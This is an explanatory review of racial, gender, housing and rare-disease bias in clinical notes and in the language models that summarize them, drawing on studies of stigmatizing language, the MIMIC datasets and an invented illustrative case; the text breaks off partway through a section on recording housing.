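# Bias by race, gender, housing and rare disease in clinical notes and in the models that summarize them

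## Clinical notes, the datasets made from them and the models that summarize them

Clinicians write down what they see, think and do for each patient, and the next clinician relies on those notes. A patient's race, gender or housing can affect how clinicians describe them, and a rare disease may barely appear in the notes. Language models, which produce text by predicting likely next words, now learn from such notes, summarize them and draft new ones. A biased or incomplete note can therefore distort a summary for readers who never met the patient.

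### The record and its notes

An electronic health record is a patient's digital file, with structured fields for diagnosis codes, test results and medication. The rest is free text, which makes up roughly 80% of the record according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, an account of a project at five London hospitals. Each free-text entry is a clinical note. The admitting doctor writes up the complaint, history, examination and plan. Progress notes follow during the stay, specialists add consult notes, nurses chart their shifts and radiologists report on scans.

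Clinicians write notes for their colleagues first, but insurers and billing departments read them too, and this affects how clinicians write. *What's in a Summary?* (Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2021) explains that clinicians copy text forward from earlier notes to save time and to give each note enough evidence for billing. An analysis it cites found that clinicians had typed only 18% of a typical note, copied 46%, and imported 36% from elsewhere in the record, such as a medication list. Because of this copying, a phrase written on a patient's first night in hospital can easily still be in the notes on the last day.

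When a patient leaves the hospital, a clinician writes a discharge summary of the diagnoses, results, treatment and follow-up. Its "brief hospital course" section explains what the team did during the stay, why, and what has to happen next. Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization* that busy clinicians may read only that section.

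The hospital course section of a discharge summary has to leave out much of what is in the notes. Adams and colleagues studied 109,726 admissions to a New York hospital between 2010 and 2014. The average stay produced about 19 admission, progress and consult notes totaling nearly 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the hospital course had 262. The notes mentioned 265 distinct medical concepts per stay and the summary 26. The longest passages copied from the notes were usually in the summary's opening line, which gives the patient's age, sex, main history and complaint. Anything written in that line of an early note therefore has a good chance of reaching the summary. Researchers use these clinician-written paragraphs as reference summaries to train and score models, though Adams and colleagues consider them a silver standard rather than a gold one.

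### MIMIC

Few hospitals release their notes, because free text can identify people. The best-known exception is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a series of databases from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital builds them with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Software removes names and other identifiers and shifts each patient's dates. Researchers can use the files after they complete a training course and sign a data use agreement (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*).

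MIMIC-III, released in 2015, covers more than 40,000 patients. It includes notes written during the stay as well as the discharge summary, so a model can be trained to produce the summary from the notes. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) identifies this as the database's distinguishing feature. MIMIC-IV covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. It is much larger, with about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations since version 3.0, according to *M3*, but its only free text is discharge summaries and radiology reports. Aali and colleagues therefore took the hospital course out of each discharge summary as the target and used the rest as the source, which gave them 270,033 pairs. A model trained on those pairs summarizes text that a clinician has already condensed, which is easier than summarizing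 all the notes from a stay.

Much of the field's evidence comes from this one hospital. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies from January 2019 to June 2024. Half used MIMIC, only four gave any patient demographics, and none reported a bias assessment.

The patients represent little more than the hospital's own emergency and intensive care population. In the release that Johnson and colleagues describe, patients in intensive care were 65 years old on average, and 44% were women. Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people, covered 45% of those stays, and Medicaid, for people on low incomes, covered 8%. Across all hospital admissions in the database, the average age was 59 and 52% were women.

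The racial mix depends on which part of the database a study uses. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* reports that its cohort of 160,016 emergency visits was 59.7% White, 26.2% Black, 10.0% Hispanic and 3.7% Asian. *Potential source of bias in AI models* used 15,601 intensive care stays to study sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its cohort was 68.8% White, 10.8% Black, 3.8% Hispanic and 2.9% Asian, with 14.6% in other or unspecified groups. The two studies used different selection rules, so their figures are not a clean comparison of the emergency department and intensive care. Still, studies that compare groups within intensive care will have relatively few Black and Hispanic patients. The categories are also coarse. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* notes that MIMIC-IV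 puts race and ethnicity into one field and that deidentification merged some of its values.

Before releasing the dataset, the MIMIC-IV team deleted the Social History section from every discharge summary because, in their view, it typically held information irrelevant to medical care and made patients easier to identify. Clinicians would normally use that section to record that a patient lives in a shelter. Models trained on these notes therefore get information about housing only where a clinician mentioned it in another section.

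### The models

A fine-tuned model is a language model trained further on a specific dataset, here clinical notes and their summaries. This training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output resembles what clinicians wrote, including their choices about what to leave out. A prompted model is a general model that follows written instructions, sometimes with an example or two, without further training. Its output reflects patterns in the general text it was trained on, and it too may repeat wording from the notes.

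Aali and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting. They fine-tuned Llama2-13B, an open model, on 2,000 pairs of notes and summaries for each range of note lengths, and prompted GPT-4 with a single example. The two models scored about equally well on automatic measures of similarity to the clinicians' summaries. Five clinicians then rated summaries of 30 short notes without knowing their source, and preferred GPT-4's to both the fine-tuned model's and the original clinicians'. Fine-tuning was more common in older work. Of the 30 studies that Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed, 23 used it and 10 worked on prompts. But the London project used a prompted GPT-4, and general models now seem to be the usual choice.

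An AI scribe works from a conversation instead of a file. Kuhn (2026) describes the steps in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. A microphone records the consultation, speech recognition produces a transcript labeled by speaker, and a language model rewrites the transcript as a draft note. The clinician then corrects and signs it. Each step uses only the output of the previous one, so later steps can't recover a sentence that the microphone missed. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five scribe products in which about three quarters of the errors were omissions, meaning clinically relevant facts missing from the draft. Readers may find omissions harder to notice than unsupported statements, which are claims with no basis in the source (often called hallucinations).

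Kuhn also cites a finding that speech recognition transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients in home-health visits. That finding covers only the transcription step, not the finished note. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, looked at six published evaluations of scribes in real clinics and found that none included an analysis by language or demographic group.

Physicians' use of AI to summarize charts has grown quickly. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered about their own practice, 28% used AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. The same share used it to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes. These figures are self-reported and are probably too low by now, because 64% of the physicians who considered chart summaries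 relevant to their work expected to be using them by the end of the year. Use was lower in Britain in August 2025, when 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care* used a scribe.

Some hospitals have built summarizers into their record systems. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital scored 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which summary in each pair a model had written. The model's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85% of the model's summaries and 96% of the physicians'.

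Models have thus begun to process text that other models wrote. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, simulated this with 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, a dataset old enough to contain no AI text. They had one model add a hedged, unconfirmed diagnosis to an existing note and another write a summary of the hospital course. With their main model, the added diagnosis appeared in about a quarter of the summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it does not. Standard quality scores did not detect the change. Liu and colleagues did not study stigmatizing language, which is wording that doubts, blames or disparages a patient beyond what the clinical facts require, but it would be surprising if such language in a note did not also carry over into summaries.

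### What counts as bias

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* quotes a definition of bias as "systematic errors or disparities within decision-making processes that disproportionately affect specific subgroups". This definition suits a model that predicts who has depression. Summarizing a note is not a decision, so for notes and summaries the definition also has to cover how patients are described.

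Notes about two groups of patients can differ for several reasons. The patients may have different illnesses, or one group may have the same illness more severely. Accurate notes should then differ, and this difference is not bias. Clinicians may also have ordered fewer tests or given less pain relief to one group, which the notes record correctly. Or they may have described similar patients in different words, writing that one "reports" pain and another "claims" it. Unequal care and unequal description are both bias. A model is also biased if its summaries differ between groups in ways that the patients' conditions do not justify.

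The data alone are often not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. In the sepsis cohort from MIMIC-IV, non-White patients received a median of 2,060 ml of fluid on their first day in intensive care, compared with 1,690 ml for White patients. This difference could reflect unequal care, but the non-White patients may have needed more fluid, since they had slightly higher lactate, a blood marker that tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen. However, the median organ failure score did not differ by race. Some patients may also have received less fluid before they reached the unit, but the database does not record fluid given before then.

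Unequal care also leaves gaps in the record. If nobody orders a test, there is no result to summarize, so even a faithful summary will contain less information about the patient who wasn't tested. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* compares testing of Black and White emergency patients in Boston and Michigan for this reason.

The harm can take two forms, which researchers who study fairness in machine learning call representational and allocational. Representational harm is unfair description, and it harms a patient even if her treatment stays the same. If a clinician unfairly describes her as difficult in the record, she may read it herself, and strangers may form an opinion of her before they meet her. Allocational harm is unequal allocation, where a patient gets less of something, such as pain relief, a specialist's time or a bed. Unfair description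 can lead to unequal allocation, but a study that finds more disparaging words in one group's notes does not prove that the group received worse treatment.

### An invented case

The patient, the note and the summary below are invented. The woman has acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly complete the production of heme, the iron-containing part of hemoglobin. Chemicals that build up along the way cause attacks of severe abdominal pain, usually with a soft abdomen and unremarkable scans. Missed meals can set off an attack, and so can certain drugs, among them sulfonamide antibiotics. The admitting doctor writes:

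> 34-year-old woman with acute intermittent porphyria, living in a women's shelter since March. Two days of severe abdominal pain and vomiting. Insists pain is 10/10. Abdomen soft, CT normal, sodium low at 127. Taking trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole since Monday for a urinary infection. Works evenings and often misses the shelter's only hot meal. Noncompliant with hematology follow-up; two appointment letters went to her old address. Urine porphobilinogen sent, result pending. Plan: stop the antibiotic, give IV glucose, start hemin if the result is high.

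A summarizer turns this into:

> 34-year-old homeless woman, noncompliant with care, who insisted on 10/10 pain despite a normal CT. History of chronic abdominal pain. Given IV fluids and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection. Advised to keep her appointments.

The doctor wrote "insists", which casts doubt on the patient's account where "reports" would not. The summarizer made this worse by adding "despite a normal CT", which presents a typical finding in porphyria as evidence against her. It also changed "noncompliant with hematology follow-up", which referred to two missed appointments, to "noncompliant with care", which is a remark about her character.

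**Housing.** The note recorded where the patient had been living since March. The summary reduces this to "homeless woman" and omits her missed meals, which may have helped cause the attack, and her old address, which explains the missed appointments. Unless the address is corrected, the next letter will go there too.

The summary replaces the rare diagnosis, porphyria, with "chronic abdominal pain", which the note does not support. It also omits the pending urine test and the plan for hemin, the specific treatment. The worst error is that it makes the antibiotic the doctor meant to stop look like part of the patient's treatment. Real summaries can also make mistakes about rare illnesses, though evidence is thin. Two clinicians checked 104 generated summaries against MIMIC-III records for *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation*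 (2025). They found few disagreements, mainly in complex cases that involved rare illnesses and the timing of events.

The description harms the patient as soon as someone reads it. Allocation harm occurs if a nurse on the next shift withholds her pain relief or gives her another dose of the antibiotic. A reviewer who checks the summary against the note would catch the lost diagnosis and the wrong drug, but would not flag "insisted", because that word is also in the note.

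## How notes describe patients differently by race and gender

Researchers who search notes for stigmatizing language look for words such as the admitting doctor's "insists." They have searched many millions of notes, almost all from American hospitals. In the large studies, this language appears more often in notes about Black patients than in those about White patients. The size of the difference varies, largely because the researchers counted different words. The evidence on differences between women and men is more limited and mixed.

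### Doubt, blame and disparagement

In *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*, Park, Saha and colleagues (2021) read 600 notes by 138 physicians at an urban outpatient clinic. They started without fixed categories and picked out every passage that seemed to convey a feeling about the patient. The negative passages questioned the patient's credibility, expressed disapproval, stereotyped the patient, portrayed the patient as difficult or stressed the physician's authority. Most of the language counted in later studies expresses doubt, blame or disparagement.

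Clinicians can cast doubt on a patient's sincerity or competence. Writing that a patient "claims" or "insists" something, or is "adamant" about it, suggests that the patient may not be telling the truth. Calling the patient a "poor historian", medical shorthand for someone who gives a muddled account of their illness, suggests that the patient's account is unreliable. Quotation marks can have the same effect. One physician in the sample wrote that a patient took albuterol, an inhaled drug, for "chronic bronchitis", which makes both the diagnosis and the patient's understanding of it look doubtful.

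Blaming language, commonly words like "noncompliant" and "refused," presents a missed dose or appointment as a personal failing. Park and colleagues did not object to recording the fact itself. They classed "neglected to refill her blood pressure medication" as disapproval, but they classed as positive a note that a patient had stopped taking iron because it made her constipated, since it gives her reason.

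Disparagement includes labels such as "belligerent", "drug seeking" and "difficult patient". It also includes mockery, as when a physician quotes a patient's dialect for no clinical purpose.

The table below pairs each type with a neutral version. The rewording of "claims" comes from *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024), and the rewording of "poor historian" comes from *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025). The other neutral versions also state the fact and, if the clinician knows it, the reason.

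| Type | Stigmatizing wording | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about sincerity | She claims her last drink was 3 weeks ago. | Her last drink was 3 weeks ago. |
| Doubt about competence | Poor historian. | Patient unable to provide a complete history. |
| Blame | Noncompliant with insulin. | Missed several insulin doses because she could not afford them. |
| Disparagement | Substance abuser. | Has a substance use disorder. |
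| Disparagement | Bandage got "a li'l wet". | Bandage got slightly wet. |

The drawback of the first rewording is that it states as fact something the clinician has only heard, and some patients misremember or lie. Beach and colleagues accept that a clinician may need to record doubt in such cases, but they are concerned that clinicians do so more often for one racial group.

Researchers disagree about which words are stigmatizing. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review of the field, cites a definition based on "unintended meanings" that can perpetuate power dynamics, which could cover much of ordinary medical prose. Lee and colleagues go further than most and count "reports", "states" and "denies" as expressions of doubt, because "the patient reports numbness" leaves open whether the patient had numbness. But physicians have used "denies" and "complains"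 this way for nearly 200 years, and many would use "reports" as a polite substitute for "claims". Beach and colleagues excluded such words because clinicians often use them without doubting the patient.

### From word list to odds ratio

The simplest way to count stigmatizing language is to search for a list of words. In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022) searched 48,651 admission notes written at one academic medical center in 2018. They took their search terms from language guidelines and studies on diabetes, substance use and pain.

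Their list included "failure" and "control", which can imply fault, as in "failure to control her sugars". But clinicians also write "heart failure", "respiratory failure" and "pain control". "Failure" appeared 25,899 times in these notes and "control" 14,634 times, and most of those uses were probably harmless. The article reports stigmatizing language in only 1,197 notes, so most of these matches can't have counted as stigmatizing. Its account of the method does not explain which ones did.

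After a keyword search, a classifier can remove many false matches. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, began with 15 descriptors, among them "noncompliant", "aggressive" and "refuse". The lead author labeled 6,818 sentences containing these words as negative, positive or out of context. The out-of-context sentences included "non-adherent bandage" and "using a non-compliant balloon", which refers to a medical balloon that resists stretching. The team trained a classifier on two thirds of the sentences and tested it on the rest, and it reached an F1 score of 0.935. F1 combines the share of the classifier's flags that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

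Beach and colleagues used ClinicalBERT, a small language model already trained on clinical text, to identify sentences that cast doubt on a patient's credibility. The model had to learn to count "he insists he has stopped drinking" but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist," which makes the patient sound demanding but doesn't question his credibility.

The final step is a regression, a statistical model that estimates how a patient's race or gender relates to the wording of the notes when other recorded factors, such as age, insurance and diagnosis, are held equal. Most studies report the result as an adjusted odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups. The 95% confidence interval around the ratio shows roughly which values are compatible with the data.

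Odds ratios are easy to misread when the language is common. If 70% of White patients' notes contain a listed word, an odds ratio of 1.21 implies that about 74% of Black patients' notes do. If only 1% of White patients' notes contain one, the same ratio implies about 1.2%.

### Black and White patients

Besides Himmelstein and colleagues' admission notes, five large studies compare notes about Black and White patients:

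- Sun and colleagues analyzed 40,113 history and physical notes, which clinicians write when they first assess a patient, from the University of Chicago in 2019 and 2020.
- Lee and colleagues used 54,936 admission notes from three hospitals in one northeastern health system.
- Beach and colleagues had by far the largest set, with 13.1 million notes about 1.5 million patients in a mid-Atlantic system.
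- Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, covered 18,646 patients who gave birth at two hospitals between 2017 and 2019.
- Dadwani, Wesevich and colleagues, in *Use of Stigmatizing Language in Pediatric Clinician Notes*, examined 79,475 notes about children.

| Study | What it counts | How common it is | Black compared with White patients, adjusted (95% interval) |
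|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Terms about diabetes, substance use and pain | 2.5% of notes | 0.67 percentage points higher (0.15 to 1.18) |
| Sun and colleagues | 15 negative descriptors | 8.2% of patients | Odds ratio 2.54 (1.99 to 3.24) |
| Lee and colleagues | 13 doubt terms, including "reports" and "denies" | 71.0% of notes | Odds ratio 1.21 (1.14 to 1.28) |
| Beach and colleagues | Terms that undermine credibility | 0.82% of notes | Odds ratio 1.29 (1.27 to 1.32) |
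| Hulchafo and colleagues | Four categories of stigmatizing language | 49.3% of patients | Odds ratio 1.16 (1.03 to 1.31) |
| Dadwani and colleagues | 11 terms in children's notes | 6.2% of notes | Odds ratio 1.35 (1.13 to 1.61) |

Estimates of the prevalence of stigmatizing language range from under 1% to 71%, mostly because studies use different lists of what counts. A figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which list was used. Hulchafo and colleagues' categories are so broad that they include "complained of itching on palms/soles" as an example of difficult-patient language. Prevalence can be even higher in emergency departments. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* cites a range from 53% to 81.2% there, depending on the racial group.

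All six studies found a racial gap in the same direction. Sun and colleagues' gap was unusually large even before adjustment, with 11.3% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients having at least one negative descriptor. Their list focuses on behavior, with words like "agitated", "refuse" and "combative", and clinicians' descriptions may differ most in this area. The hospital or the early pandemic may also have contributed. Beach and colleagues found a much smaller absolute gap. About 11 in every 1,000 notes about Black patients undermined the patient's credibility, compared with 7 in every 1,000 about White patients.

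In the credibility study, Black patients' notes had 1.16 times the odds of containing language that questioned the patient's sincerity (1.14 to 1.19) and 1.50 times the odds of containing language that questioned their competence (1.47 to 1.54), mostly "poor historian" and its variants. They also had 0.82 times the odds of describing the patient as a good or reliable historian (0.79 to 0.85).

By contrast, terms about drug or narcotic seeking were less common in Black patients' notes than in other patients' notes after adjustment. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians know the stereotype and avoid these terms. Himmelstein and colleagues had found "drug seeking" more often in notes about Black patients, but their comparison of single words was unadjusted and the phrase occurred only 26 times.

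Results for other groups are mixed. Beach and colleagues found no overall difference between Hispanic and White patients in language that undermines credibility (odds ratio 0.99, 0.95 to 1.03), but clinicians questioned Hispanic patients' sincerity less often and their competence more often. Asian patients' notes contained less of this language than White patients' notes (odds ratio 0.85, 0.81 to 0.89), and Himmelstein and colleagues also found less stigmatizing language for Asian patients.

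In the births study, Black patients' notes had more stigmatizing language but also more positive language (odds ratio 1.20, 1.06 to 1.35), such as records of the patient's preferences. The odds ratio for stigmatizing language fell from 1.39 with no adjustment to 1.22 after adjusting for demographics and 1.16 after adding details of the birth. At that last stage, the gap in difficult-patient language was no longer clear (1.11, 0.97 to 1.26). The researchers then added clinical risk factors such as preeclampsia, and from that model they report two differences, both in positive language. Another weakness is that 45% of the race and ethnicity data were missing, and the researchers filled them in with an algorithm that uses names and addresses.

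Some of the categories in the births study also mix clinicians' wording with patients' circumstances. Hulchafo and colleagues count a note that the baby's father works for a prominent company as language of power or privilege, which was less common in notes about Hispanic patients than White patients. The difference may reflect who works for prominent companies as much as what clinicians choose to record. They also count a note of cocaine use in pregnancy as marginalizing language, although an obstetrician needs to know about it.

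In children's notes, the racial gap depended on age. Dadwani and colleagues estimated that at one year old, Black patients' notes were 0.5 percentage points more likely than White patients' notes to contain stigmatizing language, with an interval that includes zero (−0.8 to 1.6). At 16, the difference was 3.0 points (1.2 to 4.9). The gap may be wider at that age because clinicians hold teenagers responsible for their own care, as they do adults. The study also reports an odds ratio of 1.78 for Black children with a chronic illness compared with White children without one, but this figure combines the effects of race and illness.

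*Disparities in Documentation* (2025), a University of Minnesota study, is less informative about how common the problem is, because it includes only encounters whose records contained a word from its list. In these 12,238 encounters, several negative terms, including "noncompliant" and "disrespectful", were more frequent for Black patients, while "compliant" and "polite" were more frequent for White patients. For anyone who summarizes records, the most useful result is that a negative description was twice as likely as a positive one to reappear in later encounters, whatever the patient's race.

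In *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes*, Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues (2024) measured the tone of 12,905 notes. Notes about Black patients had more negative adjectives and more words of fear and disgust than notes about White patients, and notes about Hispanic patients had fewer positive adjectives. This is weak evidence of stigma because the researchers adjusted for age but not for how ill the patients were, and their list of fear and disgust words includes "abnormal", "adverse" and "distress", which any note about a sicker patient would contain.

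### Women, men and gender-expansive patients

Researchers have usually adjusted for a patient's sex rather than making it the main comparison. Lee and colleagues and Beach and colleagues both did this, and neither team presents a difference between women and men as a finding.

Himmelstein and colleagues found that, across all admission notes, women's were 0.20 percentage points less likely than men's to contain stigmatizing language, a result compatible with no difference (−0.54 to 0.13). Among patients with chronic pain there was no clear difference, but among patients with a substance use disorder, women's notes were 1.11 points less likely to contain such language (0.12 to 2.10). In Sun and colleagues' raw figures, women were also less likely than men to have a negative descriptor, making up 51.2% of patients with one and 56.4% of those without.

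This does not show that clinicians describe women fairly. Lists of terms about addiction, aggression and missed treatment may be better suited to detecting criticism of men. Sun and colleagues included "hysterical" in their list but rarely found it. A note that attributes a woman's chest pain to anxiety would contain none of the listed words.

*Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* looked for subtler differences in the vocabulary of 1.8 million critical care notes. Its analysis suggests that physicians focus more on emotion and write more impersonally when the patient is a woman, and that they expend more cognitive effort on Black women than on other groups. It infers attention and effort from patterns of word use, which don't show whether a particular note is unfair.

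Race and sex may also interact, so that Black women face more doubt than either category alone would predict. An earlier outpatient study had found such an interaction, so Lee and colleagues tested for one in their admission notes, but they found none.

The gap is wider for gender-expansive patients, whose gender identity falls outside the usual male and female categories. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) collected 754 notes from MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset on which many summarizers are trained. They searched for terms such as "transgender" and "nonbinary", checked that each term referred to the patient, and labeled the notes by hand. Stigmatizing language appeared in 62.3% of the 366 notes about gender-expansive patients and 25.5% of the 388 comparison notes. The adjusted odds ratio was 4.87 (3.54 to 6.70).

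Much of this was misgendering, which occurred in 152 of the 366 notes. These notes used a pronoun, name or label that conflicted with the identity recorded in the same note. Misgendering almost never happens to other patients, so including it guarantees a large gap. Excluding it lowered the share to 41.8% and the odds ratio to 2.12 (1.54 to 2.91). The lower odds ratio better measures whether clinicians also doubt, blame or disparage these patients more.

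Even the smaller figure may be misleading. Xue and colleagues adjusted only for race, age and language, so differences in illness could explain some of it. The groups also differ greatly in age, with patients under 30 accounting for 46% of the gender-expansive notes but 11% of the others. To check their result, the researchers drew 100 samples, which they say had equal numbers of notes from each group within every combination of age, race and language. Each sample has 307 notes per group, but the published age counts would allow at most 180, so it is unclear what was balanced. A keyword search also finds only patients whose identity a clinician wrote down, and those may be the patients whose identity drew comment.

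In the same corpus, excluding misgendering, notes about Black patients had 2.33 times the odds of containing stigmatizing language compared with notes about White patients (1.46 to 3.72). The interval is wide because fewer than 100 of the notes concern Black patients.

### Illness, behavior and hospital as explanations

These numbers could have explanations other than bias. The Black patients in these studies may more often have had illnesses that clinicians describe in such words, missed treatment, or gone to hospitals where everyone writes this way.

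Illness explains part of the gap. In Beach and colleagues' data, 16.6% of notes about Black patients and 9.3% of notes about White patients concerned someone with a substance use disorder. The odds ratio for any language that undermines credibility was 1.55 before adjustment and 1.46 after adjustment for age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter. Adding substance use disorder, severe mental illness, department and the clinician's role lowered it to 1.29. Together, these adjustments removed almost half of the excess odds.

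Other results are harder to attribute to illness. When Sun and colleagues repeated their analysis without patients who had delirium, substance use or other mental and behavioral diagnoses, the odds ratio was 2.88 (2.03 to 4.11), no smaller than before. Himmelstein and colleagues accounted for the severity of patients' diabetes or substance use disorder, and notes about Black patients were still about two percentage points more likely to contain stigmatizing language in each group.

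Differences between hospitals are easier to deal with, because researchers can compare patients within the same hospital. Lee and colleagues did this and also adjusted for each clinician's writing habits. The gap appeared at all three of their hospitals, though its size varied. Himmelstein and colleagues found that almost none of the variation in their notes came from differences between authors, so a few harsh writers can't have produced the result. Hulchafo and colleagues could not tell which of the two hospitals a note came from, so they could not adjust for the hospital.

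Behavior is the hardest of the three. "Noncompliant" may be an accurate report that a patient did not take her medicine, and none of these studies has an independent record of which patients did. Sun and colleagues point out that racial differences in adherence often reflect cost or distrust of medicine. A clinician who writes only "noncompliant" in such cases blames the patient for something she may not control. That wording would be unfair, but it would not show that clinicians describe the same behavior differently depending on race.

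Two checks make other explanations for the racial differences in wording slightly less likely. Himmelstein and colleagues reran their analysis with neutral alternatives to the stigmatizing terms. If Black patients gave clinicians more to write about, the neutral terms should also have been more common in their notes, but the researchers found no such pattern. Lee and colleagues found that the frequency of words such as "a" and "the" did not differ by race either. This makes a general difference in writing style less likely, but it does not test whether patients behaved differently.

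Confusion could explain why clinicians call more Black patients poor historians, though missed medicine can't. Sun and colleagues excluded patients with dementia, but Beach and colleagues don't list dementia or delirium among their adjustments, and both make it harder for a patient to give a clear history. The phrase may also reflect the clinician's failure to get a clear account more than the patient's ability to give one. Beach and colleagues raise this possibility, which would still be a problem for Black patients, though a different one from disbelief.

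Adjusting for insurance and chronic illness may also hide some of the inequality that researchers want to measure, because both are partly the result of unequal treatment. Sun and colleagues published unadjusted estimates for this reason. Adjusting for diagnosis codes poses a similar problem, because the codes come from what clinicians document. If clinicians were quicker to diagnose a substance use disorder in Black patients, adjusting for that diagnosis would conceal part of the bias. Himmelstein and colleagues mention this risk but know of no evidence that coding differs by race.

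A gap that remains after regression adjusts for the factors in the record does not prove that clinicians described similar patients differently, because the record never contains everything they saw. To test that, researchers would have to ask clinicians to write notes about identical patients. Still, the gap persists across different word lists, hospitals and adjustments, and unrecorded illness and behavior are unlikely to explain all of it. How much of it is unfair description is uncertain, so the 2.54 from Chicago is not a measure of clinicians' prejudice.

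### How accurate the detectors are

The automated counts depend on the detectors, and recent ones are good but still make errors. Beach and colleagues' classifier labeled 92% of test excerpts correctly, with F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.89. In the births study, the F1 score was 0.9 for marginalizing language but only 0.6 for language that questions a patient's credibility. The detector found language questioning credibility in the notes of only 16 of 18,646 patients, so the study offers almost no evidence about that kind of language.

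A detector's errors matter most when they are more common for some groups than others. Equal error rates usually make a real gap look smaller, but a detector that wrongly flags more notes about Black patients could create a gap where none exists. Beach and colleagues consider this unlikely, but they did not test it, and the raw difference in their data is only about 4 notes per 1,000. Hulchafo and colleagues do not report accuracy by race either.

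Xue and colleagues tested their detectors for differences by gender identity but not by race. Their best model correctly classified 88.6% of the comparison notes and 76.4% of the notes about gender-expansive patients. The published scores imply that, among notes with no stigmatizing language, it wrongly flagged 7 of 27 about gender-expansive patients and 6 of 59 comparison notes, a difference of about 16 percentage points. Setting a separate threshold for each group cut the difference to under 7 points with no loss of overall accuracy. When misgendering was left out of the definition of stigmatizing language, the difference was under 4 points before any change to the thresholds.

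These figures come from 151 test notes, so one more false alarm on a gender-expansive note would raise that group's false alarm rate by almost 4 points. Notes about the same patient could also appear in both the training and test sets, which may have made the models look better than they are.

Detectors from earlier work, which had not been trained on this corpus, mostly erred by missing stigmatizing language in gender-expansive notes, so they would understate the gap between those notes and the comparison notes. The best model after further training would also understate it. That model raised more false alarms in gender-expansive notes but also missed more cases there. It flagged 42 of the 72 gender-expansive test notes, although 45 contained stigmatizing language, and 23 of the 79 comparison notes, although only 20 did. The 4.87 and 2.12 odds ratios avoid this problem because they are based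 on human labels.

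## How housing and other social circumstances are recorded

Race and gender have their own fields in the record, but housing often doesn't, so a patient's file may not show that she lacks a stable home, even after a week in hospital. Clinicians who do record housing mostly use free text, which a summarizer may cut. The same is true of other social determinants of health, the living conditions that affect a patient's health, such as income, food and transport.

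### Codes, forms and free text

Diagnosis codes are the easiest place to look for a patient's social circumstances. ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, has "Z codes" for circumstances that are not illnesses, such as homelessness (Z59.0). But Yao, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Identification of Eviction Status from Electronic Health Record Notes*, point out that it has no code for eviction, so there is no specific code for a patient who is about to be evicted.

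Clinicians rarely use these codes. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied cancer patients in Boston, 48 of whom had an adverse social circumstance in their notes. Z codes identified one of the 48, while language models that read the notes identified 45. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues (2025) used a model to find social circumstances for 95.8% of patients in Nantes, compared with 2.8% using ICD-10 codes. Both comparisons are weak evidence about homelessness because they included many other circumstances. The Boston team counted being single or having a young child as adverse, since such patients may need extra support, and the French categories included marital status and smoking.

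Codes seem to do better for housing itself. *The ENACT network is acting on housing instability and the unhoused* (Harris, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which billing codes identified 58.5% of the people found to have unstable or no housing. The others were identified only through notes or address data. The true share is lower, because the total leaves out people whose housing problems were never recorded.

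Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, found a housing code for only 33 of 182 pregnant patients (18%) whose notes described current or past unstable housing. The share is probably lower among patients in general, because the researchers selected patients who had either a housing code or the word "homeless" in their notes. Codes can also be out of date. Of 109 patients whose notes showed stable housing around the time of the pregnancy, 11 had a code for unstable housing, possibly from years before. A summarizer that relied on the code could describe these women as homeless.

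Patients report their social circumstances directly on screening forms, though their answers seem to depend on who is asking. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, compared three sources of this information for 414 adults at the University of Florida's hospitals and clinics. The patients received $25 for completing a confidential research survey. They had also answered the health system's questionnaire, either online or at a visit. SODA, a language-model tool, then processed a year of their notes.

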